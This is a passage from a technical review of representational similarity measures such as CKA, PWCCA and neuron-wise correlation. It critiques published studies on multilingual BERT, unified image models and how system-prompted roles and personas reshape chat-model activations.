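| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

A shift of 10 is no larger than a typical item's distance from the average. An analyst who saw a real CKA of 0.50 and shuffled values around 0.93 might conclude that the roles arrange the items in systematically different ways, when the shift is the only systematic difference. If the analyst asked whether the roles were more similar than expected under the null, even a CKA of 0.90 would fail the test.

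Subtracting each role's mean before swapping brings the shuffled score back to 0.50. The analyst can then test the shift between the means separately. Subtracting an item's activations under role A from those under role B gives a difference vector, and swapping the labels reverses its sign. The test statistic is the length of the average difference vector, and randomly reversing the signs of the individual vectors gives its null distribution. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) sets out the general theory for such tests, covering both exchangeable and symmetrically distributed errors. Almost any change to a system prompt will probably produce a significant shift, so the length of the shift matters more than its p-value.

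### Ceilings and floors

Comparing a role with a paraphrase of itself shows how much of the difference between roles could come from wording alone. If two wordings of the same persona have a CKA of 0.97 and two different personas have a CKA of 0.95, most of the 0.05 drop from 1 may not come from the change of persona.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) used this kind of control for separately trained models. One model had spent part of its training predicting the next word, while the other had only filled in masked words. Their representations diverged by 56.5%, measured as 1 − CKA, which is not much more than the 49.7% between two models trained by the same method with different random seeds. But the layers differed greatly, and in the first eight the effect of the method was more than nine times that of the seed.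 A ceiling for roles should therefore also be computed layer by layer.

The ceiling depends on which paraphrases the analyst chooses. Changing one word may leave CKA at almost exactly 1, while a loose paraphrase may change the persona itself. It is best to use several paraphrases that differ from one another in length and punctuation about as much as the two role prompts do, since length and punctuation can shift outlier activations.

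An untrained network often gives a floor far above the level expected from shuffling. Gjølbye and colleagues checked how often a word's ten nearest neighbours included a word that differed from it by one letter. The chance level was 0.6%, but the untrained vision model reached 33%. The DINOv2 models, which were trained on images, reached 35% to 44%, around 60 to 70 times the chance level but only slightly above the floor.

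To get a baseline for two roles, the analyst would run the untrained network under both prompts. Random weights might barely respond to the system prompt, so the baseline CKA could be close to 1. A lower CKA in the trained network would then mean that training had made it respond to the prompt, and the two roles might still share a great deal. The baseline reflects only similarity that comes from the input and architecture, so a trained network's CKA can fall below it.

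### Items that must move together

Every permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that the shuffled data would be as probable as the real data if the null hypothesis were true. Shuffling prompts individually violates this assumption when some of them share a topic or template, because it breaks up groups that exist in the real data under both roles.

In the earlier example of 100 texts with 100 tokens each, two unrelated roles had a debiased CKA of about 0.11. Shuffling the 10,000 tokens individually gives scores with an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.00014, so 0.11 would wrongly look highly significant. Shuffling whole texts, with their tokens kept together and in order, gives scores of around 0.11, so the observed score would not look significant.

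*Multi-level block permutation* distinguishes moving whole blocks from shuffling observations within them. Moving whole topics tests whether the roles arrange the topics alike, while shuffling within topics tests for agreement at a finer level than topic. Moving whole blocks is simplest when they are the same size. If every topic appears in every template, the analyst can reorder the topics and leave the templates in place.

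*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) applies the same principle to labels. It tests a classifier trained on a language model's activations by randomly reassigning four labels in each group of related scenarios, using the same reassignment for every item in the group.

Blocks reduce the number of possible shuffles, which limits how small the p-value can be. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), one test divided four directions into two pairs, which can be done in only three ways. The p-value therefore could not be below 1/3, the value every model in the study had.

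The same limit applies to system prompts. The wording of a prompt affects all the items at once, so swapping labels item by item can't show whether a result is due to the persona or to one particular wording. The analyst has to relabel whole prompts and check whether prompts for the same persona are more similar to one another than to the other persona's prompts. With two wordings for each persona, the smallest possible p-value is again 1/3, however many items there are. With three wordings each it is 1/10, and with four it is 1/35, or about 0.03, so testing at the 5% level needs at least four wordings of each persona.

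### Calibration and debiasing

Calibration and debiasing make nearly the same correction for small samples. Under the earlier approximation for partly similar roles, subtracting the average shuffled score from ordinary CKA and rescaling so that a score of 1 stays at 1 gives exactly the true CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA matched closely in simulations.

The calibrated score is somewhat lower because it subtracts the critical value instead of the average. With 20 items, a true CKA of 0.30 becomes about 0.20, but with 1,000 items the difference is negligible.

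| Problem | Debiased CKA | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Few items and many dimensions | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| The same bias in SVCCA and other indices | Does not apply | Corrects it |
| Choosing the best of many layers | No | Yes, if every shuffle repeats the search |
| Items that share a topic or template | No | Yes, if they move as a block |
| Similarity that comes from the input | No | Only in part, with restricted shuffles |
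| A few directions that dominate the score | No | No |

Debiased CKA is better for comparing scores between layers or pairs of roles, because its zero point doesn't depend on the participation ratio. Calibration is better for testing a specific hypothesis. An analyst can use both, with debiased CKA as the index and shuffling to get the p-value.

Neither calibrating nor debiasing CKA corrects for dominant directions, because the dominance is not a result of chance. In the running example with 1,000 items, the shuffled scores average only 0.004, so calibrated and debiased CKA both stay at 0.99. The p-value is the smallest possible, but this only confirms that the roles share at least one direction. To test for anything more, the analyst can remove that direction first, or shuffle only among items with nearly the same value along it. If the direction tracks word frequency, the restricted shuffle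 swaps common words only with common words and rare words only with rare ones. The shuffled scores would then also be about 0.99, and the test would correctly find no further agreement.

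## Languages and image tasks in one network: when the index or the pooling reversed the verdict

Researchers studying multilingual BERT have reached opposite conclusions about whether its languages share a representation, because they used different similarity indices and different ways of reducing a sentence to one vector. Multilingual BERT is a 12-layer Transformer that Google trained to fill in masked words in Wikipedia text from just over 100 languages. After training on a task in English, it can often do the same task in French. An "interlingua", a common representation for all languages, would help explain this.

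### Diverging or converging languages

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, concluded that the model has no interlingua, meaning a representation shared across languages. They took 15,000 sentence pairs translated into many languages and recorded the CLS token, a marker that precedes every input and serves as its summary. They then compared languages using PWCCA, the weighted average of canonical correlations. Similarity was highest in the shallow layers and fell steadily until it jumped at the last layer. They attributed the jump to a classifier with three answer classes, but the pretrained model has no such classifier. Fine-tuning did not change the downward trend.

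Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, found nearly the reverse using linear CKA. They averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, excluding special tokens such as CLS, and compared 1,000 translated sentences per language pair. In models fine-tuned on three tasks, CKA between English and Russian rose to 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined. The pretrained model showed the same trend.

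They also had evidence that did not depend on an index. They reset two layers at a time to random weights before training the model to parse English. Resetting the bottom two lowered the English score by 1.0 point and scores in other languages by an average of 15.8 points. Resetting the top two changed neither score by more than a point. Transfer therefore depends on what the lower layers learned in pretraining, although this doesn't show at which layer the activations are most alike.

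*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) also used CKA on averaged tokens, but its results only partly agree with this. In its eight-layer bilingual models, similarity was highest in the first few layers. Separately trained monolingual models were only slightly less similar to each other than the two languages within a bilingual model, so sharing weights barely changed the CKA score.

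### Three indices and two poolings

Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, tested both procedures on one version of multilingual BERT. They paired English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French, using 10,000 examples for each pair:

| | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | Languages diverge | Languages converge | Languages converge |
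| Average over tokens | Languages converge, weakly | Languages converge | Languages converge |

Only PWCCA on the CLS token reproduced the divergence. Changing either the index or the pooling was enough to reverse the trend.

A shortage of items can't explain this. With 768 neurons and 10,000 items, even unrelated activations would have an average canonical correlation of about 0.24, but that baseline would be the same at every layer. A more likely cause is that the measures depend on different numbers of directions. Del and Fishel kept only 20 directions for SVCCA, and CKA also depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, whereas PWCCA includes all 768. In shallow layers, the CLS activations of translations may agree in many low-variance directions but not in the high-variance ones. Repeating SVCCA with more directions would test this.

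### Does matching translations settle the dispute?

Del and Fishel compared the two pooling methods, taking the CLS token and averaging over tokens, without using a similarity index. For each English sentence, they found the nearest of the 10,000 sentence vectors in the other language and counted how often it belonged to the translation. With the CLS token, it almost never did in layers 0 to 4. The CLS results improved in later layers, but averaging over tokens was still about 30 percentage points more accurate.

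This weakens the case for divergence, because the decline starts from high PWCCA scores in layers where the CLS vector barely identifies the sentence. At the embedding layer, before any attention, the CLS vector is the same for every input. In the next few layers it varies only a little, and that variation could reflect incidental features that survive translation, such as length or punctuation.

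The matching test doesn't fully settle the dispute. It uses uncentred activations, so a constant offset between two languages can make it fail even if the sentences are arranged identically in both. In the first five layers, the cosine similarity of CLS vectors was close to 1 for translations and random pairs alike, so even a small offset could have hidden the differences between sentences. Subtracting each language's mean before matching would have shown whether this happened. Matching can also succeed without any shared meaning, since an average over tokens retains names and numbers that are the same in both languages.

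Del and Fishel also preferred CKA and SVCCA because these indices agreed with behavioural studies. That is a sensible way to choose an index, but an index chosen this way adds little independent support to those studies. The best evidence for a shared stage in the lower layers is still the experiment that reset those layers.

Singh and colleagues' second argument was that clustering languages by PWCCA produced a tree much like the one linguists draw, which they took as a sign that the model partitions its space by language. But such a tree could also reflect structure within a shared space, which is how Del and Fishel interpreted the language families they found when they clustered by CKA.

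Their survey of 378 language pairs found a few apparent exceptions, mainly Hindi and Urdu, which had low CKA with most other languages. Their next study gives a reason to doubt that low CKA means a language is outside the shared space.

### High CKA without shared neurons

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared nine languages using a separate model for each. The models had no weights, vocabulary or training text in common. CKA was still high, and it depended strongly on the pooling:

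| Pooling | Translations | Shuffled sentences or words |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Average with more weight on later tokens | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| One row per pair of aligned words | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Chance accounts for little of the difference, since the scores are still 0.65, 0.71 and 0.34 after calibration against the average shuffled scores. Related languages also had higher similarity scores, with 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Related languages can therefore look more similar even when there is no shared network to divide between them.

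The CKA of 0.78 that Muller and colleagues found is within the range of these separate models. The comparison is rough because the models and sentences differ, but 0.78 is not evidence that English and Russian use the same neurons.

The similarity between the separate models is still real. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation on translated sentences and used it to insert an English model's activations into a German model. In most cases, the German model then gave the English model's answer to a factual question. But the researchers had to supply the rotation themselves, and the fixed weights of a multilingual model may not supply one.

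### Near-zero CKA despite successful transfer

Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, found a case where CKA failed in the other direction. They trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in where they normalised activations. After fine-tuning on English sentence classification, all three scored 72% in French and between 70% and 72% in Bulgarian.

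In Normformer, the version with the most normalisation steps, CKA between languages rose until layer 5, then was about zero from layer 6 to layer 12. A second training run gave the same result. CKA failed to detect a similarity between the languages in layers 6 to 12, where over half of the English sentences had their French translation as nearest neighbour among 10,000 candidates.

PWCCA and SVCCA were between 0.5 and 0.8 in the same layers. Del and Fishel suspected CKA's variance weighting or normalisation but did not isolate the cause. One would expect this combination of scores if a few very large directions were unrelated between the languages while many smaller ones matched, as when the roles in the running example share only their small directions. Outlier activations that differ between languages could have this effect, and recomputing CKA without the largest directions would test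 this.

Although the CCA indices passed this test, Del and Fishel don't recommend them either. PWCCA had already produced the misleading trend in multilingual BERT, and neither CKA nor CCA scores show which particular neurons they come from.

### Average neuron-wise correlation

Their alternative, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), is the neuron-by-neuron measure described earlier, except that it averages absolute values:

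ANC = (1/d) · Σᵢ |corr(xᵢ, yᵢ)|

where xᵢ and yᵢ are neuron i's activations for the same sentences in the two languages. Del and Fishel argue that this suits the study of transfer. A linear output layer trained on English has a weight for each neuron, so it works on French most directly if each neuron responds to a French sentence as it does to the English one.

ANC showed similarity in Normformer's deeper layers. In multilingual BERT and XLM-R, ANC rose to about 0.7 and then fell, and it followed a similar curve in larger models with up to 10.7 billion parameters. The multilingual BERT result is weak support for ANC because Del and Fishel had made that pattern a condition for accepting the measure. Normformer is a better test because its matching accuracy came from a separate procedure.

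ANC has little small-sample bias. With n sentences, unrelated neurons have an average absolute correlation of about √(2/(πn)), however many neurons there are. This is 0.08 with 100 sentences and 0.008 with 10,000.

The absolute value is harder to defend. Del and Fishel include it because the next layer can reverse a neuron's sign with a negative weight. But the next layer has the same weights for both languages, so it can't reverse the sign for French alone. If every neuron responded to French with exactly the opposite sign, ANC would be 1, while a classifier trained on English would rank the French sentences backwards. Reporting the signed average as well would reveal the reversal.

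ANC also depends on the choice of axes. In the running example, suppose both roles use the same 101 directions in the same neurons. ANC is then about 0.01 if each direction has its own neuron, but 0.50 if all the neurons carry the common direction equally.

Later studies have developed other neuron-based measures. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) reports that its measure predicts multilingual performance and transfer better than CKA, CCA or ANC. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) supplements CKA with the overlap between two languages' 64 most active neurons, because CKA ignores rotation. In the encoder MetaCLIP-2, the overlap was 0.23 between well-resourced languages and 0.16 when one language had few resources.

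### A CKA of 0.9997 between English and French

Averaging over tokens causes another problem when the analyst compares the averages by cosine similarity. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's activation as a vector μ common to all tokens plus random noise. Averaging preserves μ but reduces the noise, so the averages of long texts all point in nearly the same direction. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine similarity is about

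1 / √((1 + r/m)(1 + r/n))

where r is the squared length of the noise divided by that of μ. In their simulation with random vectors, r was about 41. Two unrelated texts of 100 tokens would then have a similarity of 0.71, but shortening one of them to 30 tokens would lower it to 0.55. In the language model Mistral-7B, the ratio of the sentences' lengths explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English and French, and 33% between English and German.

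Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA instead. They report an average of 0.9997 for both language pairs and interpret it as almost complete convergence, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the average.

For the English–French result, Mitra and Kumar computed a separate CKA for each of 442 sentence pairs, using only tokens with the same written form in both sentences, and averaged the results over pairs and middle layers. Three shared tokens, which give three rows in each activation matrix, were enough to include a pair. With three rows, unrelated activations with a participation ratio of 50 would have a CKA of about 0.95, and with a ratio of 4,096 it would be above 0.999. The study uses ordinary CKA and reports no shuffled baseline. The unbiased estimator cannot be computed for pairs with only three rows.

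It is also unclear whether they centred the activations, because they describe CKA as unaffected by a shift along μ in one passage and as sensitive to shifts in another. Without centring, μ would push every score towards 1.

They also don't specify whether the marker at the start of each text counts as a shared token. The marker's activations are the same in both languages and are often outliers. Suppose a pair has nine ordinary tokens with unrelated activations, and the start marker lies ten times as far from their average as a typical token does. Agreement on the marker alone would give a CKA of 0.999.

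It's unclear which of these problems produced the 0.9997. Average CKA between Python and three other programming languages was 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B, so the procedure doesn't always produce values near 1. But the average was 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B, and such a large gap between two closely related models could easily come from outliers rather than from how the models represent programming languages.

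At most, the result suggests that tokens written identically in both languages, such as names and numbers, have similar relative positions within a sentence. It doesn't show that translated words or whole sentences have similar arrangements. A better test would take one shared token from each sentence pair, exclude the start marker, and compute debiased CKA over the resulting 442 rows, with a shuffled baseline. The criticism of cosine similarity still holds, because it follows from the formula and the simulation.

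### Understanding and generating images

Studies of image models also appear to conflict. *UniFork* examined Emu3-base, a single Transformer trained to both interpret and generate images. For each task, the study averaged the activations over each image's tokens and measured how many of the image's nearest neighbours, among 500 images, were also its nearest neighbours according to the text prompts. This overlap rose and then fell with depth, following nearly the same curve for both tasks.

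In separate specialist models, alignment with text kept rising through the layers for understanding but fell in the deeper layers for generation. Versions of Emu3 fine-tuned for each task showed the same difference. *UniFork*'s claim that full sharing forces a compromise is based on this difference.

The study's training experiment partly supports this. Separating the upper half of a small model by task raised its score on GenEval, an image-generation benchmark, from 0.28 to 0.33, while a generation specialist scored 0.36. On MME-P, an image-understanding benchmark, the score rose from 1,203 to 1,229. But the fully shared model's 1,203 was already higher than the understanding specialist's 1,177, so sharing also had some benefit.

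Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVA*, analysed Emu3 and Show-o, another model with a shared Transformer, and found that the tasks diverged in the middle layers. For understanding, the model received an image and a request to describe it. For generation, it received the same image with 20% to 60% masked and had to fill in the gaps, guided by the caption. Their main measure was

residual = ‖G − Π_U G‖² / ‖G‖²

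where G holds the image-token activations during generation and Π_U projects onto the principal components of the activations during understanding. The two sets of activations began close together, separated in the middle layers and partly came together again near the output. A second measure, the number of effective dimensions that generation adds to understanding, followed the same course. Conflict between the two tasks' training gradients was mildest in the middle layers, which fits the idea that separation reduces interference.

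The notation doesn't make clear whether the projection keeps directions in activation space or patterns across tokens. If it keeps directions, the residual is 1 minus the subspace overlap, so it measures location. If it keeps patterns, the residual is 1 minus the share of variance that linear regression can predict, so it measures arrangement.

The findings are compatible because *UniFork* never compares the two tasks with each other. Suppose each image has ten nearest neighbours under each task, and three of the ten match the text in both cases. The tasks then have the same alignment score, but they could share all ten neighbours or none. The residual could be high even if they shared all ten. If generation used the same pattern as understanding but in different neurons, the *UniFork* curves would coincide, while the residual, interpreted as a measure of location, would be 1.

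The inputs also differ in *DIVA*, where only the generation task has a masked image, so some of the divergence may come from the mask. Lu and colleagues could check this by asking the model to describe the masked image as well. The version of Emu3 may also matter, since fine-tuning separated the curves in *UniFork*.

A direct test would give one version of the model the same masked images under both tasks and compute debiased CKA and subspace overlap at each layer. The same measures, computed between two differently worded requests for a description, would provide the ceiling.

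## Prompted roles in chat models: high CKA beside probes and semantic axes that tell the roles apart

System prompts allow the cleanest comparison of two roles because the network reads exactly the same items under both, with no need for translations or masked images. The published results still seem to conflict. Some researchers found CKA close to 1 between differently prompted runs of one chat model, while probes and semantic axes easily distinguished prompted roles.

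### Clinical roles in Qwen2.5

In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a chat model reasons differently when its prompt gives it the role of a medical student, a resident or a senior specialist. They gave several models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, multiple-choice questions from three medical benchmarks. The role prompts described doctors of different ranks and specialities, and the controls were a neutral instruction and irrelevant sentences such as "This is a sentence." They concluded that role prompts change a model's style but not its reasoning.

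Qwen2.5-72B answered 72.3% of the questions in one benchmark correctly when prompted as a medical student and 70.7% when prompted as an expert doctor. Most differences in accuracy between roles were not statistically significant.

The evidence about representations is much harder to assess. CKA between clinical roles in Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, which Liang and colleagues interpret as a nearly complete overlap of the representation spaces. They give the general formula for CKA, but not the number of items, the kernel, the HSIC estimator or how they combined tokens into rows. They also report no shuffled null and no CKA for the neutral and irrelevant prompts. Those control scores would have been the most useful, because a CKA of 0.97 between the medical student prompt and an irrelevant prompt would mean that the high scores have nothing to do with clinical roles.

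There is some reason to expect such a result, because CKA seems to be high for Qwen2.5-14B under almost any prompt. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang) compared 20 very different system prompts with a run that had no prompt, and CKA was at least 0.95 in 81% of the model's layers on average. The two studies may have built their matrices differently, though.

Having too few items probably isn't the main cause of the high CKA. With 100 questions and a participation ratio of 50, an observed CKA of 0.96 would correspond to a true value of 0.94. Dominant directions are a more likely cause, since in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a single direction holds nearly all the variance across tokens. The roles also share every question, and centring removes any constant shift between them. Measuring how much each of these contributes would require recomputing CKA from the activations.

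The heatmap also shows only one CKA value per pair of roles, apparently averaged over all layers. If 43 of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers had a CKA of 1 and the other five had 0.62, the average would still be 0.96.

### Silhouette scores

Liang and colleagues support the CKA result with silhouette scores, which measure how distinct clusters are. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

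(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean clearer clusters. It was 0.12 to 0.14 for the clinical roles and 0.11 for both control prompts. The k-means algorithm produced the clusters, and it is unclear whether they correspond to the roles or to groups of questions within each role.

Even if the clusters are the roles, the roles could be easy to distinguish despite a score of 0.13. For example, if two roles each vary along 100 directions with variance 1 and their means are 8 apart, typical distances are √200 = 14.1 within a role and √264 = 16.2 between roles, so the silhouette is 0.13. A linear probe with its threshold halfway between the means would still identify the role correctly more than 99.99% of the time. The silhouette is low because the distances include variation along all 100 directions, while the probe uses only the direction that separates the means.

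The roles overlapped heavily in the plot of the first two principal components, but this plot has the same limitation because the directions that identify a role may have little variance.

### Does the ablation support the conclusion without CKA?

Liang and colleagues also tried to disable the neurons that respond to each role. They averaged the activations over tokens with and without the role prompt, took the absolute difference for every neuron, and chose the four layers with the largest average difference. In those layers they set the 5% of neurons with the largest differences to zero.

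In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on one benchmark fell by 5.1 percentage points for the resident, 6.0 for the medical student and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. Disabling the neurons chosen for one role lowered another role's accuracy about as much as disabling that role's own neurons. For the medical student and the resident, the difference was not significant in either the 14B model (p = 0.317) or the 32B model (p = 0.362).

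This would be good evidence against role-specific circuits if the neurons chosen for each role were different, but the study doesn't report how many neurons the roles share. There are two reasons to expect a large overlap. First, outlier neurons have the largest activations, and adding a role prompt changes the number of tokens over which their values are averaged, so they could show the largest differences for every role. Second, comparing activations with and without a role prompt also picks up whatever all role prompts have in common.

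In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) measured this common part for six occupations in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the activations under the default prompt from those under each role prompt, using the same questions. Between 36% and 84% of each resulting vector's squared length lay along one direction shared by all six roles. If the same is true of clinical roles, much of what Liang and colleagues removed was common to all the clinical roles.

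Accuracy is also a poor measure for this test. The roles had nearly equal accuracy before the ablation, so removing everything specific to the resident, and nothing else, should leave accuracy unchanged. A more relevant measure would be whether the model still answers like a resident.

The size of the damage is also uncertain. A separate sensitivity analysis of an unnamed model reports an accuracy drop of 0.460 on the same benchmark with the same settings, about nine times the drop in the main experiment. From a starting accuracy of about 70%, such a drop would leave the model at about 24%, roughly chance for questions with four options. Any two sets of neurons that reduce accuracy to chance cause equal damage, whether or not they belong to different roles.

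The ablation therefore only weakly supports the claim that the roles use the same circuits. The finding that role prompts did not improve medical answers still holds, because it depends on neither the ablation nor CKA.

### Similar professions, different shifts

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that even closely related professions produce distinct role vectors. The vectors for a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law were 37° apart in Llama-3.1-8B and about 50° apart in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers extracted each role's vector 30 times, and every extracted vector was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's.

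These vectors are average differences from the default prompt, so they consist of constant shifts, which CKA does not detect. But the activations came from the model's answers, and a lawyer's answers may use different words from a professor's, so some of the separation could reflect the text the model had already written.

Distinct vectors also do not guarantee distinct behaviour. Adding a role's vector in Qwen raised the share of answers fully in that role from 9.3% to 32.0%. In Llama, the best gain was 7.0 percentage points, and it disappeared when the model sampled tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one. The Llama vectors were just as reproducible as Qwen's, so a stable representation of a role may have little effect when added to the activations.

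### Twenty system prompts in 17 models

In a broader study, Usama and Chang compared 17 chat models from eight families, using four prompts in each of five categories: minimal instructions, personas, safety, output format and subject area. They ran 100 general queries through each model with each prompt and without any. Their main measure, penetration, is the share of layers in which average CKA with the unprompted run falls below 0.95. The averages below cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

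| Category | Example | Average penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Bullet points only | 44.5% |
| Subject area | A cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests related to violence | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

They compute CKA separately for each of the 100 queries, with the query's tokens as the matrix rows, and average the scores. This tests whether the tokens within a query keep their relative positions when the system prompt changes. The model could arrange whole requests quite differently under two personas, for example by how harmful the requests are, and CKA could still be high because the model preserves the differences between nouns, verbs and punctuation under both.

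Single queries also provide few rows, which biases CKA upward. With 15 tokens and a participation ratio of 15, unrelated activations would have a CKA of about 0.5, and a true CKA of 0.90 would appear as 0.95. These figures are rough because tokens are not independent. The bias can't explain why CKA drops for personas, but it may hide smaller changes.

To justify the threshold, Usama and Chang compared halves of the data recorded under the same prompt. The average CKA was 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and they describe 0.95 as about 300 standard deviations lower. The correct figure is about 16, since (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 = 15.7. A score below 0.95 is still unlikely to come from sampling the data, but this comparison doesn't measure how far CKA falls when someone rewords a prompt without changing the role.

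The minimal prompts partly fill this gap. "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to the user" ask for little beyond the model's default behaviour, and they moved few layers below the threshold. The much greater effect of personas is good evidence that a persona does more than add text before the query. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts. Misplaced outliers at punctuation marks are also an unlikely explanation, since all the non-empty prompts contain a full stop.

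Differences in penetration between model families are less convincing. Penetration was 17.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 59.4% in an 8B model derived from Llama 3.1. Usama and Chang attribute such differences to how each architecture uses its instructions. But Qwen-2.5-7B has a dominant component even when the first token is excluded, whereas Llama-3.1-8B does not. If that component barely responds to the prompt, it would keep CKA high in Qwen however much the other directions changed. Recomputing penetration without the largest component would test this explanation.

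The baseline may also differ between model families. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note that Qwen's default setup includes a line describing the model's identity, which a role prompt replaces. If the unprompted Qwen runs included that line, they had a system prompt too.

### Why the probe and CKA disagree

Usama and Chang also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the system prompt's category. In the 14 smaller models, the probes' accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1.0.

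The probe's input was the difference between the prompted and unprompted activations for the same query. Subtracting the unprompted activations removes most of the query's content but keeps the constant shift, which centring removes before CKA is computed. High CKA is therefore compatible with the probe's success, since a prompt that only shifted the activations by a constant would have a CKA of 1 and the probe could still identify its category.

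The probe's accuracy may also overstate how well the model represents categories. The data contained 1,900 difference vectors from 19 prompts. The study used five-fold cross-validation but does not mention keeping each prompt's examples in the same fold. If the split was random, the probe may only have learned to recognise the 19 wordings.

A comparison with other similarity measures fits the same explanation. Across conditions, CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance but only 0.03 with the cosine similarity of the raw activations. Procrustes distance is normally computed after centring, so a shift doesn't affect it or CKA, but does affect cosine similarity. The low correlation between CKA and cosine similarity could mean that the size of the shift is only weakly related to how much the tokens are rearranged, although outlier neurons could also have distorted the cosines.

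### Encoding without restructuring

Usama and Chang interpret the contrast to mean that every layer contains information about the prompt, but only some layers reorganise their computation in response. Safety prompts are the extreme case, which they describe as "seen" but not deeply "acted upon". They suggest that this explains why users can so easily circumvent safety instructions in a system prompt.

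This is a reasonable description of the geometry. A prompt can shift the activations without changing their arrangement much, and combining a probe with CKA is a good way to detect that. The inference from geometry to behaviour is weaker. The study cites earlier work in which a single direction controlled refusal. A safety prompt that moved every activation along such a direction by the same amount could strongly affect refusals while leaving CKA at 1.

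The queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, but had no category of harmful requests. A prompt to refuse violent requests gives a model little reason to answer such queries differently, whereas a prompt to play a Shakespearean actor changes how it should answer every query. The low penetration of safety prompts may therefore reflect the choice of queries rather than a shallow response to the instruction. Repeating the experiment with harmful requests would be a simple test.

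The study also concludes that restrictive and permissive instructions use nearly identical computational pathways, because their CKA profiles across layers had an average correlation of 0.997. Each profile compares one prompt with the unprompted run, not the two prompts with each other, so the correlation shows only that their effects rise and fall at the same layers. If the restrictive prompt had CKA scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 in three layers and the permissive prompt had scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, the correlation would be exactly 1, although the permissive prompt changed the activations far more. Two prompts could also shift the activations in opposite directions and have identical profiles.

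Usama and Chang found stronger evidence in a patching experiment on ten programming tasks. In each model, they replaced the activations of the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from the unprompted run, then did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. They measured how much of the output still looked like code. Replacing the low-CKA layers had the larger effect in 16 of 17 models. In the three largest models, it changed the measure by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers. Models with higher penetration also gave more varied answers across prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

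CKA therefore seems to identify layers that matter for at least some changes in behaviour. But patching also replaces the constant shift, so it can't show whether the shift or the rearrangement was responsible. Depth could also contribute, because overwriting a layer near the output leaves the model little opportunity to restore the prompt's influence, and in many of the models CKA fell most sharply near the end. Comparing high- and low-CKA layers at similar depths would be fairer. The outcome also concerned code, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety prompts.

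### Political personas that reverse one relation

The persona experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues detected a change that a constant shift can't produce. For each persona, they built 33 semantic axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences between the activations of ten pairs of opposite words. A shift common to all words cancels in those differences, so a change in the angle between two axes means the words' activations moved relative to one another.

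The two political personas remained very similar overall. Under both, "lawyer" stayed close to "attorney", and the kind–cruel axis stayed close to the good–bad axis. But the liberal–conservative axis changed direction relative to good–bad. The liberal end pointed towards good under the liberal persona, with a cosine of 0.39, but the cosine was −0.47 under the conservative persona and near zero without a system prompt.

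Individual words showed the same reversal. Under the liberal persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis correlated at 0.75 with its position on the good–bad axis, so the model represented more liberal words as better. Under the conservative persona, it represented more conservative words as better, with a correlation of 0.79. In the unprompted model, the correlation was only 0.02.

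Kozlowski and colleagues do not report CKA, but a calculation suggests that this reversal would barely lower it. Suppose each word has a political score and an evaluative score, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Suppose also that the persona changes only the cosine between the directions that carry these scores, from 0.39 to −0.47. If the words also vary along 100 other directions of variance 1 that stay the same, CKA is 0.99. Without those directions, it is still 0.69, because each word keeps the same two scores under both personas.

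This is why the researchers analysed differences instead of overall similarity. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. This removes stable relations, such as the one between kind–cruel and good–bad, which would otherwise make any two personas look alike.

Differences between two similar quantities can be mostly noise, so the researchers checked whether the pattern recurred elsewhere. The differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between eight models from four families, and 0.64 with the corresponding differences between simple word-embedding models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts. Neither random error nor a quirk of one model would produce this agreement. Each persona had only one prompt wording, but the match with partisan texts makes it unlikely that the pattern depends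 on that wording.

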